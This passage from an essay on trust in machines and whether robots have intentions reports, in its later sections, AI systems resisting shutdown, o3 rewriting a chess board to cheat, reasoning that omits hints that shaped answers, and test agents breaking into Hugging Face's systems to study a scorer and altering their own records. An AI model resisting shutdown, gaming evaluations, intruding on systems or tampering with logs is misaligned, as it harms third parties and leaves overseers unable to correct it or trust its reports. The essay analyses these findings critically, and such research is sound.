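Friendliness mattered much more in an experiment with a physical robot. For *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sent eighty students into an outdoor area to look for cubes that would help them decipher a code. Each student took turns with a robot dog, which a hidden researcher controlled. For half of the students the dog found useful cubes, and for the rest it mostly found useless ones or none. The dog was also either attentive or indifferent. The attentive dog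 followed the students around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. The indifferent dog kept its distance and ignored their results.

The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and before they answered each one, the dog stood next to its own choice. It was wrong on five. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers than those with an indifferent one, and about as many as students whose dog had searched well. The difference between the attentive and indifferent dogs was only just statistically significant, with about twenty students in each group, but a questionnaire about the dog's reliability and ability showed the same pattern more clearly.

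A student whose attentive robot dog had searched badly said he trusted it because "it made me feel that I could count on it", though it wasn't always right. This sounds like trust in the dog's good will. Another student, however, trusted the dog's ability. She took its attention as proof that it was sophisticated and concluded that she could definitely rely on it. The two students might have given the dog the same ratings on a reliability scale and copied the same wrong answers from it, for quite different reasons.

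Similar doubts apply to humanlike features in cars. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley as one of several in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more when the vehicles had features such as a name, a gender or a voice. These features can be unrelated to how well the vehicle drives. A passenger reassured by a pleasant voice may think that the car cares about her safety, or only that a company that designed the voice well probably designed the brakes well too.

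### Whose interests the assistant seems to serve

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (September 2026) measured an AI assistant's perceived benevolence separately from its perceived ability and integrity. They showed 270 American Reddit users a post about vaccines with the assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post, and for some participants it also labelled the topic and checked the facts. Participants then rated the assistant on these three qualities and on how intelligent and how humanlike it seemed. One benevolence item was "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

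On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the assistant an average of 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. The benevolence average is close to the midpoint. The ratings varied a good deal, so some participants probably thought the assistant was on their side and others thought it wasn't. But people also tend to choose 4 when they have no opinion, and many participants may not have formed an opinion after looking at one summary of one post.

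Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and the link was strongest for ability. Among participants who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person tended to rate it as more benevolent, meaning that it had their interests at heart, but did not reliably rate it higher on integrity or ability. The standardised coefficients for seeing the assistant as personlike, which put the strength of these links on a common scale, were 0.34 for benevolence, 0.07 for integrity and 0.02 for ability.

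These are associations between answers to the same questionnaire. Someone may first feel that the assistant is looking after her and then describe it as a person, or a general liking for AI may raise both ratings. Mao and colleagues randomly varied the number of functions and whether the output came with a short explanation, but neither reliably changed any of the three trust ratings. Participants also didn't have to act on what the assistant said.

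### Why the results need not conflict

More personlike machines get higher ratings for benevolence, yet people who see more feeling in ChatGPT take slightly less of its advice. This may be because the advice concerned facts. A participant deciding whether Colombia has more people than Germany needs an adviser who knows the answer. Kindness doesn't help her, and ChatGPT has no obvious reason to mislead her. Colombatto and colleagues accept that emotions might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. But in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, trust was about the same for personal topics as for biology and history, even though the chatbots seemed more human in personal conversations.

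One person's trust could also depend on the robot's perceived good will in some situations but not others. The daughter might believe what the robot tells her about pills because it has always been right, and not care whether it likes her. If she wanted to tell it that she was tired of looking after her father, she would have more reason to think about whether it was on her side, or who else might hear. A researcher who measured only her trust in what it says about pills would conclude that good will hardly mattered to her.

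The results on competence are harder to reconcile. Kadambi and colleagues' participants cared most about competence, but in the study by Manor and colleagues, attention made up for incompetence. One difference is that people can see a chatbot's bad answer on the screen, whereas the students with the robot dog never found out whether its answers to the puzzles were right. They had also been told that it was still learning, and some described its mistakes as being like their own. People may give more weight to friendliness when they can't easily check performance or when they have an excuse for failure, but nobody has tested this by varying feedback and friendliness together.

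None of these studies varied whether people believed a machine meant well while keeping its manner and performance the same. Colombatto and colleagues measured whether people thought a machine could feel, and the other experimenters varied how friendly the machine was, which people can take as a sign of ability. Mao and colleagues measured perceived good will, but they treated it as one kind of trust, so their results can't show whether it leads people to depend on a machine.

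Other research in the review by Everett and colleagues suggests that believing a robot means well does contribute to trust. A meta-analysis found that trust in AI depends both on performance and on whether people see the system as following rules benevolently, and a separate study linked a chatbot's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity to trust in it. People also apparently trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, presumably because they imagine themselves inside. They want such a car to have good will toward them, which isn't the same as wanting it to have good character.

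A more direct experiment would give two groups the same care robot, with the same record and manner. One group would learn that the manufacturer earns more for each extra pill a patient takes, and the other that it earns a fixed fee. If the first group relied on the robot less, it would have to be because they suspected a motive, although they might attribute it to the manufacturer rather than the robot.

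### A car at 85 per cent off

The experiment most similar to this one concerns used cars. When an economic offer seems too good to be true, people look for a phantom cost, a hidden drawback or motive that would explain the generosity. In earlier research, people were less willing to accept a cookie from a stranger when the stranger also offered them money to eat it. People also preferred a $205 plane ticket to a $15 one, partly because they imagined the cheap airline's planes might crash. They were less suspicious when the airline gave a reason for the low price, such as uncomfortable seats.

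In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot's generosity is as suspicious as a person's. Their 855 American participants read about being shown a car at a dealership. The car was worth about $30,000 and had a list price of $31,500. The seller, either a man or a robot, offered it for $29,900 (about 5 per cent off) or $5,000 (about 85 per cent off) without explaining the discount. In some versions the seller set its own prices, and in others it had to negotiate them with a manager.

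Participants rated how far the seller was "motivated by self-interest" on a scale from 1 to 7. Tim averaged 5.28 and Salesbot 2.77, a very large difference given that the two were described in almost the same words. Lebrun and colleagues think this is because people regard self-interest as part of human nature and expect robots to serve whoever designed or operates them. A more ordinary reason is that car sellers usually earn commission, which a robot would probably have no use for. Participants also rated both sellers as more self-interested when they set their own prices.

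The participants also rated whether something might be wrong with the car and whether the seller or the manager had a hidden agenda. The larger discount raised all three suspicions, but it raised them less when the seller was a robot:

| Suspicion of | Rise with a human seller | Rise with a robot seller |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The seller | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| The manager | 1.10 | 0.51 |

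It makes sense that people suspected the car and the manager as well as the seller. A $5,000 price could mean that the engine is about to fail, whoever is selling the car, and a seller who follows orders can be part of someone else's scheme without having one of his own. Andras, Esterle and colleagues observe in *Trusting Intelligent Machines* that a person who buys a car doesn't have to trust each worker who made a part, as long as he trusts the firm. The same applies to suspicion, since someone who thinks that Salesbot has no interests may still think that the dealership has some.

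With the large discount, participants suspected Steve about half a point less when Salesbot was selling than when Tim was. Lebrun and colleagues had predicted no difference. Participants also suspected the car about half a point less when the seller was a robot. This suggests that people don't simply move their suspicion from the robot to the human behind it, since Steve would then have seemed at least as suspicious with Salesbot as with Tim. One possible reason is that Salesbot may have got the price wrong because of a software fault, an innocent explanation that doesn't apply to a man. The researchers didn't ask about this, so it remains a guess.

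They attribute the lower suspicion to the robot's apparent lack of self-interest, but their evidence for this is indirect. They analysed the two kinds of seller separately. Among participants who met Tim, those who thought him more self-interested were more suspicious of the deal. The same was true of Salesbot, but the link was weaker. Neither analysis tests whether perceived self-interest explains why people suspected Salesbot less than Tim. They may have done so for some other reason, such as the possible fault.

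Despite their suspicion, more participants said they would buy at 85 per cent off than at 5 per cent off, whether the seller was the robot or the man. At the larger discount, the odds of buying (the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying) were 2.25 times as high with the robot as with the man. The $5,000 was imaginary, which made it easier to risk on a car that might not start. But the seller made no difference at the smaller discount, where there was no motive to worry about.

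Participants who were more suspicious trusted the seller less, and suspicion accounted for about half of the differences in their trust. But participants could trust Salesbot without thinking it was kind. A robot with no interests of its own has no selfish motive, but benevolence also requires wanting to do others good. For an ordinary purchase, it may be enough that nobody seems to be trying to cheat. That may not be enough for a daughter who leaves her father with a robot overnight, since she may want something that would notice if he were frightened and do more than its instructions required.

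### Which jobs people would give a robot

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, commissioned a representative survey about AI-controlled humanoid household robots. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that 48 per cent of Germans were open to having one at home (18 per cent said "definitely" and 30 per cent leaned towards yes) and 47 per cent were against it. Bitkom represents companies that may profit from such robots, but it also published the less encouraging answers.

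Among the people who were interested, 87 per cent would let the robot tidy up, 77 per cent put away the shopping, 73 per cent clean, 60 per cent cook and 58 per cent look after pets. The fewest, 55 per cent, would let it care for people who need nursing. If the interested people are the 48 per cent who were open to a robot, only about a quarter of all Germans would want one to help with care, compared with about four in ten for tidying up.

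The order of the tasks fits a worry about the robot's competence just as well as it fits a gradual loss of faith in its good will as the tasks become more personal. A robot that tidies badly leaves a sock on the floor, while one that lifts an old man badly can break his hip. People might also object to robot care even if they think the robot is safe and well-meaning, because they believe their parents need human company or nurses need jobs.

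In the same survey, 46 per cent agreed that robots become creepier as they become more humanlike, and more than half feared losing control over their own homes. Neither answer shows whether people doubt the robot's competence or someone's motives. A person who fears losing control may be thinking of a machine that locks the front door by mistake, a manufacturer that records conversations, or a robot that decides it knows best.

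Pollsters could separate some of these worries by adding conditions to the question. They could ask people who refuse a care robot whether they would accept one that independent tests had shown to be as safe as a trained nurse. Those who changed their minds were probably worried about competence. They could then ask the rest whether they would accept the robot if the family controlled it and the manufacturer could learn nothing from it. Anyone who still refused might doubt the robot's own intentions, or might just want a person to sit with their father.

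## Can a machine have intentions?

Someone who doubts a robot's intentions assumes that it has some. Experiments can show how often people make this assumption, but not whether it is true. When a care robot wakes an old man to take his medicine, his family may talk about what it is trying to do, but the robot may have no more intentions than an alarm clock.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can have intentions, largely because they disagree about what an intention is. Some look for intentions in an agent's behaviour and others in the way it plans. Some think a machine could have intentions only if its states had a meaning of their own, or only if it were conscious. One could also hold that the only intentions here belong to the robot's makers and users.

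### A pattern in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction, but it also suggests an account of what intentions are. On this account, a robot intends to give an old man his medicine on time if treating it as having that aim is the best way to predict what it does, and there is no further fact about its intention to discover inside it.

We judge other people's intentions in roughly the same way. When the daughter's brother has his house valued and starts to clear the attic, she thinks he intends to sell it, without having looked inside his brain. Seeing an aim in the pattern of the robot's movements also lets her predict more than a list of those movements would. She can expect the robot to go through the kitchen if a chair blocks the hall, even if it has never done so before.

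The account may be too generous, because even a thermostat behaves as though it intends to keep the room at 20 degrees. A defender can reply that a mechanical description of a thermostat is just as short and predicts its behavior just as well, so talk of intentions adds nothing. But then whether a machine has intentions seems to depend on what other descriptions of it are available, which is odd.

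A description can also be wrong even if it predicts well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping out the answers with his hoof. "He is working out the sum" predicted the number of stamps very well. In fact, his trainer unknowingly breathed out at the right moment, and Hans took this as a cue to stop. Someone who thinks that intentions are patterns can accept this, because "he stops when his trainer breathes out" is a better pattern, which also predicts what Hans does when the trainer can't do the sum. But nobody could have told the two patterns apart just by watching the usual performance.

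### Commitment to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman, and many computer scientists after him, studied the role of intentions in planning. People want many things that they don't intend. For example, an old man may want both to watch the late film and to be fresh in the morning. Once he intends to go to bed at ten, he stops weighing the two desires, works out what he has to do beforehand, and turns down a neighbour's invitation to play cards.

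Engineers have used this model to build programs called belief-desire-intention systems. Such a program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it has reason to achieve and which plans it has adopted. If the care robot adopts the plan of giving the medicine at two, it fetches water in advance and doesn't start mopping the kitchen, because that would leave its battery flat at two. It drops the plan only if the old man has already taken the pill or can't take it. A robot that recalculated everything each second might behave the same way on most nights, but nothing inside it would count as having decided to give the medicine.

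Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed this idea in formal logic in 1990. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, summarise their account roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the outcome about, and it did not intend the opposite before it began. Much of the difficulty is in making sure the agent stays committed to the plan over time.

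An advantage of this approach is that an inspector can check whether the items on a robot's list of "intentions" rule out conflicting plans and lead the robot to prepare. The check is needed because a programmer can't create an intention just by labelling a list "intentions", any more than calling a variable "fear" makes a robot afraid.

Belief-desire-intention frameworks are less helpful with machines that learn. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that these frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. A robot that learned its job from thousands of examples may have no list of plans to inspect, even if it behaves as though it had one.

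### Meaning and consciousness

Even if a robot stores a list of planned actions, someone can ask what an entry such as "give pill at two" means to the robot. A shopping list is about milk only because people read it that way. If everything inside a computer is like the shopping list, its states get their meaning from programmers and users, and it can't intend that a particular man take a particular pill. To intend that, it would need a state that was about him regardless of how anyone read it. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and beliefs and fears have it too.

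In a discussion of language models, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) mentions several proposed requirements for genuine intentionality. John Searle held that genuine intentionality requires consciousness. Other philosophers require the right causal connection between a state and the thing it is about, or a history of natural selection that gives the state its function.

The care robot would meet some of these demands better than others. A camera points at the tray, so the robot's record that the pill is still there changes when somebody takes the pill. This at least connects the robot to the pill more directly than a chatbot is connected to the pills it writes about. The robot did not evolve, but if its makers trained it with rewards, the training strengthened the rewarded behaviour, and it is debatable whether this is enough like natural selection. Neither point would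 persuade Searle, because a camera and a history of rewards don't make a robot conscious.

Searle's condition has some appeal. If the robot isn't conscious, it has no point of view, so nothing matters to it. We may feel that trying to do something has to involve caring, at least a little, whether one succeeds. But Shevlin notes that psychologists routinely discuss unconscious motives and biases, and that researchers study the psychology of insects without assuming that insects are conscious. Someone on Searle's side could reply that unconscious motives belong to people who are conscious in other respects, though that reply wouldn't apply to insects. Shevlin sets consciousness and intentionality aside without trying to settle the dispute, and accepts that anyone who considers them essential will find his arguments incomplete.

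He is more critical of people who dismiss the question because a language model is "just" predicting the next word. To explain why, he draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that one can describe a system at several levels, such as the task it performs, the steps it follows and the hardware that carries them out. A full account at one level need not make the others redundant. For example, the care robot woke the old man both because one number was larger than another and so that he would take his medicine.

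Shevlin distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on a system's inner workings, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on them much less. He groups intention with belief and desire, so it is presumably shallow too. He suggests that language models may qualify as "minimal cognitive agents", with limited beliefs and desires that vary by degree and along several dimensions. The care robot might then have intentions in some respects and not in others. It can pursue an aim all night and find ways round obstacles, but it can't evaluate whether the aim is worth having.

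### The people behind the robot

A guest who asks his host to wake him at seven doesn't care whether she knocks on the door or sets an alarm clock. If she sets the clock, the intention to wake him is still hers. One could say the same of the care robot. Its designers decided how bad a late dose is, the family told it to look after the old man, and it carries out their intentions when it wakes him.

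Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" fits a moderate version of this view. An agentic tool can pursue goals with some independence, but its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. They accept that such a system really acts autonomously, but do not assume that it has humanlike intentions, motivations, or moral responsibility.

This view directs attention to the right people. If a nursing company programmed its robots to wake patients at five so that the day shift could start early, it would be absurd to blame the robots rather than the company.

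Appealing to the designers' intentions works less well as an account of what a particular robot is doing. The designers never considered this old man on this night, though they did intend their robots to wake patients whenever the calculation favoured it, and that may be close enough. But Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists any attempt to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Resisting is a step in its plan, just as getting the beans is. The purpose of the resistance therefore comes from the robot's plan rather than from its designers, who may have wanted the opposite.

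### A test for intended outcomes

People who disagree about what intentions are can still ask which outcomes, if any, a robot was aiming at. Ward and colleagues offer a formal test for this. The test covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, such as writing with the intention of finishing a paper, but not plans for the distant future.

The basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been certain anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he had been sure of getting the money anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. But he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

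The care robot's choice illustrates this with numbers. Suppose again that its designers score a late dose at −10 and a broken night at −3, and that they also subtract 0.5 if the noise wakes the neighbour behind the thin bedroom wall. If the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the old man will wake by himself in time, waiting still scores −4, but waking him scores −3.5 instead of −3. The robot therefore wakes him, and expects to wake the neighbour as well.

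To find out what it intended, we make an outcome certain even if the robot waits, and calculate the value of waiting again.

| What would happen anyway | Utility of waiting | Utility of waking him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | −4 | −3.5 |
| He takes the medicine on time | 0 | −3.5 |
| The neighbour wakes up | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −3.5 |

If the old man were certain to take his medicine on time, waiting would be better than waking him, so the robot intended him to take it on time. If the neighbour were certain to wake up, waking the old man would still be better than waiting, so the robot did not intend to wake the neighbour.

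The last row shows why the test needs a further condition. When both outcomes are certain, waiting is again the better choice, but only because of the medicine. Ward and colleagues therefore count as intended only the smallest set of outcomes whose certainty makes the alternative as good. This excludes the outcome for the neighbour, which makes no difference to the choice.

The test also counts the means to a goal as intended. If the old man had been certain to be awake at two, the robot could have handed him the pill without making a noise, so it intended to wake him. By the same reasoning, the coffee robot intends to get the beans and to stay switched on.

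In the formal version, π is what the agent did (strictly a policy, or rule for acting in every situation) and π̂ is an alternative. The agent intended the outcomes *Y* if, for some alternative,

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with *Y* fixed in the settings *W*]

The left side is the expected total utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative, except that the outcomes *Y* take the values they would have had under π. The condition holds for the medicine (−3.5 ≤ 0) but not for the neighbour (−3.5 ≤ −4.5). An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set *Y* that meets this condition and no smaller set meets it.

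The settings *W* are the circumstances in which the agent's action makes a difference, and this set too must be no larger than necessary. On some nights the old man would have woken by himself at two. If the robot wakes him on such a night, it does not intentionally cause him to take the medicine on time, because he would have taken it on time anyway. The robot can't tell which kind of night it is and has the same purpose on both, but Ward and colleagues are asking what an agent intentionally *causes*, which also depends on whether its action makes a difference.

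Testing sets of outcomes allows for actions done for several reasons at once. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. If one of these benefits were guaranteed whether or not she donated, she might still donate to get the others. She would keep her money only if enough of them were guaranteed together, so the test has to consider them as a set. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend this outcome because it plays no part in her decision.

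Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion of intention. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to claim insurance for the aircraft may have no wish to kill the passengers, but the law can treat their deaths as indirectly intended because they are almost certain to follow. The test covers only direct intent, but on the broader notion the robot might well have intended to wake the neighbour.

### How much depends on the model

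Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar test six years earlier, and Ward and colleagues built on it. An agent intends to *affect* something if another action would be at least as good, provided that thing already had the value the agent's action would give it. The agent then intends to *bring about* whichever value it likes best among those it considers possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives. She prefers that he survive, so she does not intend his death even if he dies.

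Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because the best possible result may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine an algorithm that chooses videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. It does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends him to watch when its choice of video keeps him watching, which is much closer to ordinary usage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves noticed that their definition fits uncertain actions less well. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, but it would be odd to say that she intends to.

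They also show that whether someone intended an outcome can depend on how the situation is described, even when the facts are the same. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander sends it round a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intended the trolley to hit him but did not intend to kill him, since the impact would have stopped it even if he had survived. If the model has a single variable for both, the bystander intended to kill him.

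What someone intended also depends on which alternative their action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who can take either of two jobs with the same pay. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intended to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Similarly, in the robot's case, the medicine explains why it woke him, but not why it used a buzzer when it could have used its voice.

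Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. For a simple planning robot, though, a natural choice is to use the variables and options in its program. If the program has no variable for the neighbour, the robot can't have intended to wake her.

### What an outside observer lacks

To apply the test as it stands, the daughter would need to know what the robot believes about the consequences of each action, how it values them and which alternatives it considered, and she can't see any of these. Knowing the true consequences would not be enough. In an example that both papers borrow from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was.

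Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version of the test, which an observer can use without knowing the agent's goals. The observer makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent acts differently. For example, the daughter could give her father his pill at five to two and see whether the robot still wakes him. On another night, she could ask the neighbour to stay up. If the robot lets her father sleep on the first night but wakes him on the second, this suggests that it intends him to have the medicine and doesn't intend to disturb the neighbour.

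They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however the observer changes its circumstances, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. The observer must also share the agent's picture of what causes what and be able to make enough changes. Real machines often don't meet these conditions. If the robot's camera is dirty and it doesn't notice that the pill has gone, it will wake the old man anyway, and his daughter may wrongly conclude that it never cared about the medicine.

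The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it leaves the heating off if the room is warmed by other means. Ward and colleagues accept that, under their definition, anything that adapts may count as having intentions, and say that the definition becomes more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. This raises the same difficulty as treating intentions as patterns. The test can identify what a system's behaviour is directed at, but it can't show that being directed at something is all there is to intending it, so Searle could accept every result in the table and still deny that the robot intended anything.

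Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make the user say "banana". When a user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that it was a good choice, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. This behaviour is consistent with an intention to make the user say "banana", not just name any fruit.

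Another result was much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once his knowledge was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than make the user's knowledge certain. A useful control would be to name the explosive without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal could not be attributed to his knowledge.

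### Trained goals, actual goals and stated goals

Designers who write a robot's utilities by hand can check what it is supposed to achieve. A learned system's goals are harder to check, because training rewards certain results without determining which goal the system will follow afterwards.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. The coin is normally at the far right end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same behaviour, and the agent had learned the second instead of the intended first.

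Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to this agent. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, so that it was bound to collect the coin, it still ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin, according to the test.

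The same thing could happen to the care robot if its makers trained it with rewards instead of writing its utilities. Suppose they reward it whenever a sensor detects that the pill has left the tray. If the patient then swallows the pill in every training session, the robot may learn to get medicine into patients or only to empty trays. The family would not notice the difference until the patient dropped his pill behind the bed and the robot left anyway. His daughter could find out earlier by giving him a spare pill, leaving the one in the tray, and seeing whether the robot still tries to empty it.

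Asking a robot about its intentions may not give a reliable answer. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, as GPT-4 did in one version of the banana game. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether such text reflects the process that produces the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models hints about the correct answers to test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not always mention the hints.

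The robot may therefore have been trained to get medicine into patients, work to empty the tray, and write in its log that it is protecting the old man's health. People who locate its intentions in its makers will say it intends to get medicine into patients, while people who look for a pattern in its behaviour will say it intends to empty the tray. Nobody has a good reason to accept the log entry as its intention without checking it against what the robot does.

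### Reading motives into AI systems

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, fear that researchers already find motives in AI systems too easily. They examine research on "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers would not want, and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange.

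The mistake was a failure to rule out more ordinary explanations, and Summerfield and colleagues see the same failure in some research on AI. In one kind of experiment, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, it may be trying to survive, or it may only be wavering between contradictory instructions. A sensible control would be to tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better, since wavering there would not suggest a sinister motive. If models resisted shutting down much more often than they stuck to the first dessert, contradictory instructions alone would not explain the difference.

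Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is stronger against some results than others. In a study of chess, researchers counted a model as cheating if it altered the board or made an unexpected move that might have been meant to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may simply be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the claim that OpenAI's model o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games. They don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and say they want better evidence because the danger could be serious.

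They also criticise researchers' choice of words. A model that can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations doesn't necessarily know that it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. Ordinary grammar makes misleading wording hard to avoid. Freire and colleagues observe that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" describes the program as if it were a speaker.

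Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is useful when a model threatens someone in a story that researchers wrote to encourage threats, because its behaviour there may not predict what it would do elsewhere. But an actor has intentions of his own, such as giving a good performance. Shevlin makes a related objection, that talk of roleplay usually presupposes someone who is playing the role. If nobody is playing the role, we can't use the comparison to work out what the model really intends.

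Comparing an AI system to an actor is also less reassuring when the system can affect things outside the story. An actor who plays a burglar steals nothing, but an AI system with access to a bank account could "play" a thief and move real money. Its victims would need to know what it was trying to do with the money, whatever they thought about its true character.

### A motive in an official report

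Investigators already judge the intentions of machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder, the agents did so to steal the solutions to a test. A month later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, and not by stealing answers.

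METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents discussed their aims in both, so the investigators could compare what the agents told one another with what they wrote in their own reasoning. The investigators also found that the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. This makes METR's account more plausible, because an agent with that belief would have little use for a stolen answer and a good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

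Caution is still warranted because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and describes those agents as often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing, and the agents under investigation had altered some of their own records on a small scale. The doubts about written reasoning also apply here, and the word "seemed" is appropriate.

The behavioural test suggests a way to check the motive. Investigators could run the same agents in a sealed copy of the original setting, telling some exactly how the scorer worked and giving others only the answers. If METR is right, the agents told about the scorer should mostly stop trying to break in, while those given the answers should keep trying. A third group would need an equally long but irrelevant message, to check whether any new information would change the agents' behaviour.

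According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The quotation marks are sensible, but engineers can use the findings without deciding whether the agents were conscious or had intentions in Searle's sense. Hiding the answers more securely might have prevented the attack if the agents wanted the answers, but it would have made little difference if they wanted to understand the scorer.

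## What makes a machine's decision good or bad?

People can know what a machine was aiming at and still disagree about whether it decided well. Suppose the care robot lets the old man sleep because he will probably wake in time for his medicine, but he sleeps until four and misses his dose. His daughter calls the decision bad because of the missed dose, while an engineer who reads the robot's log calls it good because waiting was the better choice given what the robot knew.

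The daughter and the engineer agree on the facts but mean different things by "good". The daughter is judging the result, and the engineer is judging the choice based on the information the robot had at the time. A lawyer might ask only whether the robot followed a rule, such as never giving a dose without the man's consent. A family friend might care about the motive and ask whether somebody programmed the robot to let patients sleep for their own good or to save wear on its motors.

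The same differences arise with people. A drunk driver who gets home safely has made a bad choice with a good result. A clerk who applies every regulation to a customer he dislikes, hoping she will give up, follows the rules from a bad motive. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between a driver's character, whether he keeps the traffic rules and whether he has a collision. They report that character had the most consistent influence on how people judged ordinary driving.

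### Braking or swerving

An invented example shows how a choice can be good by one standard and bad by another, even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. A self-driving car comes round a bend and finds a fallen branch in its lane. If it brakes, there is a 2 per cent chance that the car behind will run into it and break a passenger's wrist, a harm that the designers score as 10. If it swerves, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will hit someone standing out of sight and crush his leg, which they score as 100. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected harm:

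Braking: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2

Swerving: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

A car that minimises expected harm will swerve, while one that avoids the worst possible outcome will brake, because braking can cause nothing worse than a broken wrist. Either choice will usually turn out well but can turn out badly. If the car swerves and crushes a man's leg, swerving was still the better choice by the standard of expected harm. A single accident is therefore weak evidence of how well a car chooses.

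Minimising expected harm makes most sense for someone responsible for many cars. If a million of them met this branch, braking would break about 20,000 wrists and swerving would crush about 1,000 legs. The designers judged a crushed leg to be ten times as bad as a broken wrist, so by their scores swerving would do half as much harm as braking. If a crushed leg is more than twenty times as bad, the cars should brake.

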